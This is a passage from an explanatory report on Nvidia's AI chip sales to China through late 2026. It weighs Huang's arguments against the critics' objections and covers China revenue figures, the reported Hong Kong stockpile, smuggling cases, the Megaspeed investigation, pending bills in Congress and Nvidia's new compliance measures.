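Prices showed that the approvals left demand unmet. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Some buyers were getting small quantities of H200s through intermediaries.

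Companies also turned to weaker cards. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s at a combined list price above $35 billion, according to the same report. That is nearly $12,000 a card, and the total far exceeds what Nvidia earned from all Chinese customers in fiscal 2026. These orders may not all become sales, because Beijing had already stopped purchases of another card that Washington allowed, the RTX Pro 6000D.

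### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting to enter the mainland. Neither Nvidia nor the Hong Kong government responded to Reuters' questions.

Nvidia's revenue is much too small for it to have sold that many. Press reports in late 2025 put the price for Chinese customers at around $27,000 a chip:

600,000 × $27,000 = $16.2 billion

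Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to October 2026, which would be about 89,000 chips at that price. Sales in the previous quarter were below $890 million, or at most another 33,000 chips. Nvidia counts Hong Kong as part of China in its accounts, so these figures should include sales to buyers who stored the chips there. To sell 600,000 chips for the combined revenue, Nvidia would have had to charge about $5,500 each.

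The revenue roughly fits the reported deliveries. If "several" internet companies received 10,000 chips each, perhaps 30,000 to 70,000 reached the mainland, and the revenue could also include some chips that buyers had paid for but not received.

The stockpile and revenue figures could both be right if Nvidia still owned most of the chips, because a company does not record revenue on goods it has not sold. Tom's Hardware reported in August that Nvidia held around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, which gives this explanation some support. Nvidia's inventories were large enough to include them. Its products cost it about a quarter of their selling price, so 500,000 H200s might appear in its books at $3.4 billion, and its inventories totaled $31.6 billion in July. Its write-down on the H200 was small by comparison, but that may be because the chip also has buyers outside China.

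The chips' reported location is harder to explain, because Hong Kong counts as China under US export rules and Nvidia should have obtained a licence and paid the 25 percent tariff for each chip there. In late August Nvidia said it had shipped only "a fraction" of what its licences allowed. It would be strange for the company to pay billions of dollars in duty over the next ten weeks on chips that China had not agreed to admit. A large stock of H200s intended for China probably existed, but the figure of 600,000 in Hong Kong is doubtful, and it cannot be a count of chips that Nvidia had sold.

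### Market share and revenue

Huang often described Nvidia's losses in China in terms of market share. In May 2025 he said its share had fallen from nearly 95 percent four years earlier to 50 percent. By October 2025 he was saying it had gone from 95 percent to zero.

He meant Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI accelerators, though he did not publish the data or say whether he was counting chips or dollars. A share of zero meant that Nvidia was selling almost no new accelerators there at the time. Chinese companies kept using the H20s and H800s they already owned, and Nvidia continued to sell gaming and workstation cards in China. The figure does not describe 2025 as a whole, since Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April.

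China's share of Nvidia's revenue depends on how Nvidia assigns sales to countries. Until 2025 it used the billing address, so sales to a Chinese company billed at a Singapore office did not count toward China's share. On this basis, Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Revenue by Geography* gives $17.1 billion for China in fiscal 2025 and $23.7 billion for Singapore, although Nvidia said it shipped very little to Singapore.

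In late 2025 Nvidia began assigning revenue to countries by the location of the customer's headquarters, and it recalculated earlier years the same way. The change raised China's fiscal 2025 total by almost half, to $25.0 billion, although the underlying sales were the same, according to *Segment Information* in Nvidia's annual report.

The newer method can instead overstate sales to China. It classifies sales only by the direct customer, so if Lenovo, which is headquartered in Hong Kong, buys chips for servers it sells in Europe, the sale may count as Chinese. In the quarter to July 2026 Nvidia attributed $7.9 billion to China, but Hopper data-centre chips shipped there brought in less than $0.9 billion. The other $7 billion or more came from other products or from chips that went elsewhere, and Nvidia does not say how much came from each.

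For the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia predicted revenue of $108 billion, plus or minus 2 percent, assuming none from data-centre computing products in China. It took in $115.8 billion, including the $2.4 billion of Hopper products it sold there. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives the forecast for the following quarter as $130 billion, again with no such revenue from China. Nvidia had made the same assumption since at least February, so it was not new in November, but the announcement that it had stopped shipping was a change of policy.

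| Period | Total revenue | China, by billing address | China, by customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | $26.9bn | $7.1bn (26%) | Not published |
| Fiscal 2023 | $27.0bn | $5.8bn (21%) | Not published |
| Fiscal 2024 | $60.9bn | $10.3bn (17%) | $12.3bn (20%) |
| Fiscal 2025 | $130.5bn | $17.1bn (13%) | $25.0bn (19%) |
| Fiscal 2026 | $215.9bn | Discontinued | $19.7bn (9%) |
| Quarter to 26 April 2026 | $81.6bn | Discontinued | $4.6bn (6%) |
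| Quarter to 26 July 2026 | $96.2bn | Discontinued | $7.9bn (8%) |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $115.8bn | Discontinued | $2.4bn (2%), licensed Hopper products only |

*China includes Hong Kong. The October 2026 figure leaves out all other sales to Chinese customers, so it is not comparable with the rows above it.*

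## Huang's argument for selling to China, his critics, and the smuggling cases

Huang's case for selling to China changed little between 2025 and 2026, but he reversed his position on smuggling. In May 2025 he told reporters in Taipei that US export controls had been "a failure" because they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster. A week later, he complained on Nvidia's earnings call that a $50 billion Chinese market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", as ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) recounts. He made similar arguments to podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 and again before House committees on 1 December.

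Nvidia stands to gain from selling chips to China. When Huang visited Congress, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told reporters, "I don't consider him to be an objective, credible source," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*. But most of Huang's claims are about matters of fact, and by late 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence to check them against.

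### A protected market for Huawei

Huang's main claim is that a ban hands the Chinese market to Huawei. In his prepared remarks to the House, quoted in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he said Huawei could use a protected home market to build scale, technology and standards. He compared this to 5G mobile networks, in which Huawei became the world's largest equipment supplier.

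One objection to Huang's argument is that China protects Huawei regardless of US policy. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20, the RTX Pro 6000D and the H200 even when US rules allowed their sale. The 5G comparison also gives Huang little support, because Ericsson and Nokia were free to sell in China and Chinese operators still gave most of their 5G contracts to Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE.

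Huawei's bigger problem has been making enough chips. US controls keep its manufacturers from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, and high-bandwidth memory is scarce. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, estimated in December 2025 that the total computing power of Huawei's output that year was about 5 percent of Nvidia's and would fall to 2 percent by 2027.

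If that is roughly right, extra customers would do little for Huawei in the short run, because it cannot supply the ones it already has. That shortage is also why some officials care more about chipmaking machines than chips. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on the machines were crucial to keeping the American lead, ABC News reported. Huang's argument is stronger over a decade, since guaranteed demand helps pay for new factories and gives Huawei's engineers practice with real customers.

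### Keeping developers on Nvidia's software

Most AI developers write for Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, and moving to another chip means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Huang says that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they build on Nvidia's platform, their models, many of which anyone can download, will run best on American chips wherever they are used. Otherwise they will learn to build on Huawei's.

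Both sides can cite DeepSeek's experience. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia for training. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, a model that supported Huawei's Ascend chips. The company told customers that a shortage of high-end computing power was limiting the service, and that it expected to cut prices once Huawei's next systems shipped in volume. So a leading Chinese developer was moving towards Huawei, as Huang had predicted, but it was also short of chips, which was the purpose of the controls.

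Huang's critics add that dependence on CUDA gives Washington leverage only if it is prepared to cut off supply, and that until it does, the chips make Chinese models better.

### Paying for American research

Huang also argues that revenue from China pays for research in the United States. That argument was more persuasive in 2025 than it is now. Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, about a tenth of its revenue. In the quarter to October 2026, licensed Hopper chips for China brought in about 2 percent of its revenue, so the research budget is unlikely to have depended on them.

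A fully open Chinese market might be worth far more. But American customers already want more of Nvidia's best chips than it can supply, so Nvidia would earn money from some of the factory capacity used for China even without sales there.

### Whether China already has enough

In a CNN interview in July 2025, Huang said China's military did not need Nvidia's chips and would not rely on them, because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that Nvidia engineers had helped DeepSeek train models that China's military later used. Nvidia replied in January 2026 that China had more than enough domestic chips for military purposes, "with millions to spare".

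Chinese military bodies have still bought some Nvidia chips. Reuters found tenders for small batches of restricted models in 2024. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that Huang had once been certain that China was not using American chips to train its weapons, but no longer expressed that certainty under questioning in the House.

The more serious objection is that training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than existing weapons need, and the military can use a model that a civilian company trained. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has long argued that chips are the main constraint on Chinese developers. "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China," he wrote in July 2026, according to EconoTimes. Amodei has a commercial interest too, because Anthropic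 competes with those developers.

But the developers largely agree with him. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research.

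Prices also suggest that Chinese buyers don't have enough good chips of their own, because they would not otherwise pay so much for Nvidia's. In July 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, sellers in China were asking 3 to 3.5 million yuan for a server with eight Blackwell B200s, about 50% more than in the United States. By October 2026 they were asking more than 20 million yuan for Blackwell servers, roughly six times as much, though the two figures may not describe the same configuration.

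By December 2026 Huang had narrowed his case. In his written Senate testimony (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*), he said that the world's AI infrastructure should be "built on American technology" and that the United States should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. The testimony doesn't mention Huawei or research budgets. Under questioning, he defended only the sale of older generations of chips, where the government permits it. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called even that "totally unacceptable" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

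### The bills in Congress

Several bills would take some of these decisions away from the president. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers offer advanced chips to US buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern | Senate passed it within its defence bill, October 2025; negotiators dropped it that December |
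| Chip Security Act | Require exported AI chips to have a means of checking their location, and exporters to report suspected diversion | Introduced May 2025 |
| SAFE Chips Act | Stop the Commerce Department from loosening the chip limits for 30 months | Introduced December 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress 30 days to review and block chip sales to China, as it can with arms sales | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2, January 2026 |
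| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to the renting of chips over the internet | House passed it 369 to 22, January 2026 |

Nvidia fought hardest against the GAIN AI Act. It said it never deprived American customers to serve others, and that the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist". Huang called the bill worse for the United States than the Biden administration's abandoned plan to cap chip exports to most of the world. Yet the H200 rule that followed in January 2026 protects American orders in a similar way.

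Nvidia also opposed compulsory tracking hardware, which it said would create security holes and damage trust in American chips. The worry about trust was reasonable, since the CAC had cited such proposals when it summoned Nvidia over the H20.

The main obstacle in the Senate was the Banking Committee. In June 2026 its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, and other members were still asking for a vote on chip legislation, according to the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). Warren had also invited Huang to testify that month.

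The scandal improved the bills' chances. On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Supporters hoped to attach some of the measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating in early December. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign the defence bill because he wanted the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of measures passing as high as 65 percent.

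That may be optimistic, because negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act from the previous year's defence bill. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced in the next one.

### Smuggling, and what Nvidia said about it

US export rules still apply to a chip after its first sale. Diversion usually involves a company outside China that buys servers for a permitted use and then sends them on with false paperwork, often through other intermediaries. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server manufacturers, so it may be two or three sales away from whoever ends up with them.

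In one smuggling case, Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a small company in Texas, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Hsu and his associates exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, and received more than $50 million from China.

A larger case followed in March 2026, when the Justice Department charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips, and two other men tied to the company. Prosecutors alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

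During those same weeks Nvidia denied there was a problem. On 1 May 2025, after Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, Nvidia dismissed such accounts as "tall tales". On 17 May Huang said in Taipei that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He pointed out that a full Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and does not fit in a backpack. This was a poor argument because a freight company can easily move two tons and the smuggling cases involved false documents.

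After the Super Micro charges, Warren and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's remarks on smuggling had misled officials into granting Nvidia export licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). In December, Huang conceded to the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," but said it happened further down the supply chain.

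### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business and became a large buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted chips to China. According to press reports, investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, the same month Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. The request does not prove diversion, and Huang may not have known about it, but if the reports are right, Nvidia had a specific reason for doubt at about the time he spoke.

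Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, except for replacement parts that the Commerce Department allowed. Yet Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a Blackwell chip, worth about $787 million in November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Server manufacturers could have supplied them without a direct sale by Nvidia. Bloomberg also found that the number Nvidia gave US officials for chips Megaspeed had bought through such partners was 50,000 too low.

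None of this proves that the chips went to China, since Megaspeed could legally run them in Malaysia. Nvidia said in November 2025 that its inspections had found everything in place. But Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, and two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

Nvidia has also given different accounts of its dealings with Megaspeed and the government's part in them. In November 2025 it said it had asked officials whether it needed to stop dealing with Megaspeed, and that they had said no. In about August 2026 its general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped dealing with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang, one of its former executives. After Teter testified on 2 December, lawmakers said his account differed from Jensen Huang's, ABC News reported. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*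 (Gioino, 2026) describes a Republican senator's demand for Commerce Department letters that would show what the government had told Nvidia.

The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send them American technology, which BIS will probably refuse. Bessent had complained publicly that Commerce had not acted sooner, and had asked whether Nvidia knew it was selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies", according to AsiaOne's *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). These were the department's first additions to the list in over a year. It had held off listing more than 100 other companies, including DeepSeek, while the administration tried to avoid a new quarrel with Beijing.

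Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Huang told the Senate he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. By early December, US prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed, Nvidia or either Huang. A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or its chief executive.

### Huang's resignation and return

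Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. US officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, but US intelligence agencies have made no official determination, and China calls the suspicion groundless. Huang says he never gave her confidential information. Trump, who calls Huang a "brilliant guy" and wants him "on our side", pushed for his return, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the directors. The board then reinstated Huang on 23 November. In early December, House and Senate committees were still investigating, and Democrats were still looking into Nvidia's influence on the Megaspeed case. The Senate Banking Committee had authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear on 17 December.

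### The November 2026 measures

Nvidia announced compliance measures on 30 November, the day before Huang's House interview. *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Morales, 2026) lists three senior posts reporting to the chief executive, for compliance, security and global intelligence. Nvidia already had a chief security officer, but the reporting line changed. Nvidia's board had earlier set up a committee to oversee export controls.

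In its most practical measure, Nvidia said it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing power, to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify where chips are and who is using them. Nvidia had launched the software in May as a free service for monitoring the health and integrity of large groups of chips, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The programme would cover more than 100,000 chips. Megaspeed's reported imports in November 2025 alone were more than a sixth of that number. Huang acknowledged to senators that some customers and countries might not accept the software.

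Nvidia also said it would support efforts in Congress to limit the types and number of chips that can go to countries of concern. Stepansky (2026), in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, calls this a pivot for Huang, who had long lobbied for looser rules.

Checking a chip's location does not stop a Chinese company from legally renting one abroad. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Export controls had mostly applied to shipping chips, and a chip in Malaysia that someone in Beijing uses over the internet has not been shipped to China.

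The Commerce Department has tried to close this gap without waiting for the Remote Access Security Act, through a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, so the rule still controls the chips rather than the rental of computing power. Nvidia said it would apply the rule to data centres worldwide.

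The rule could matter more to Chinese developers than the H200 licences did. Unnamed sources cited by *The Business Times* say Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. Such a delay would be hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that China already has all the computing power it needs.
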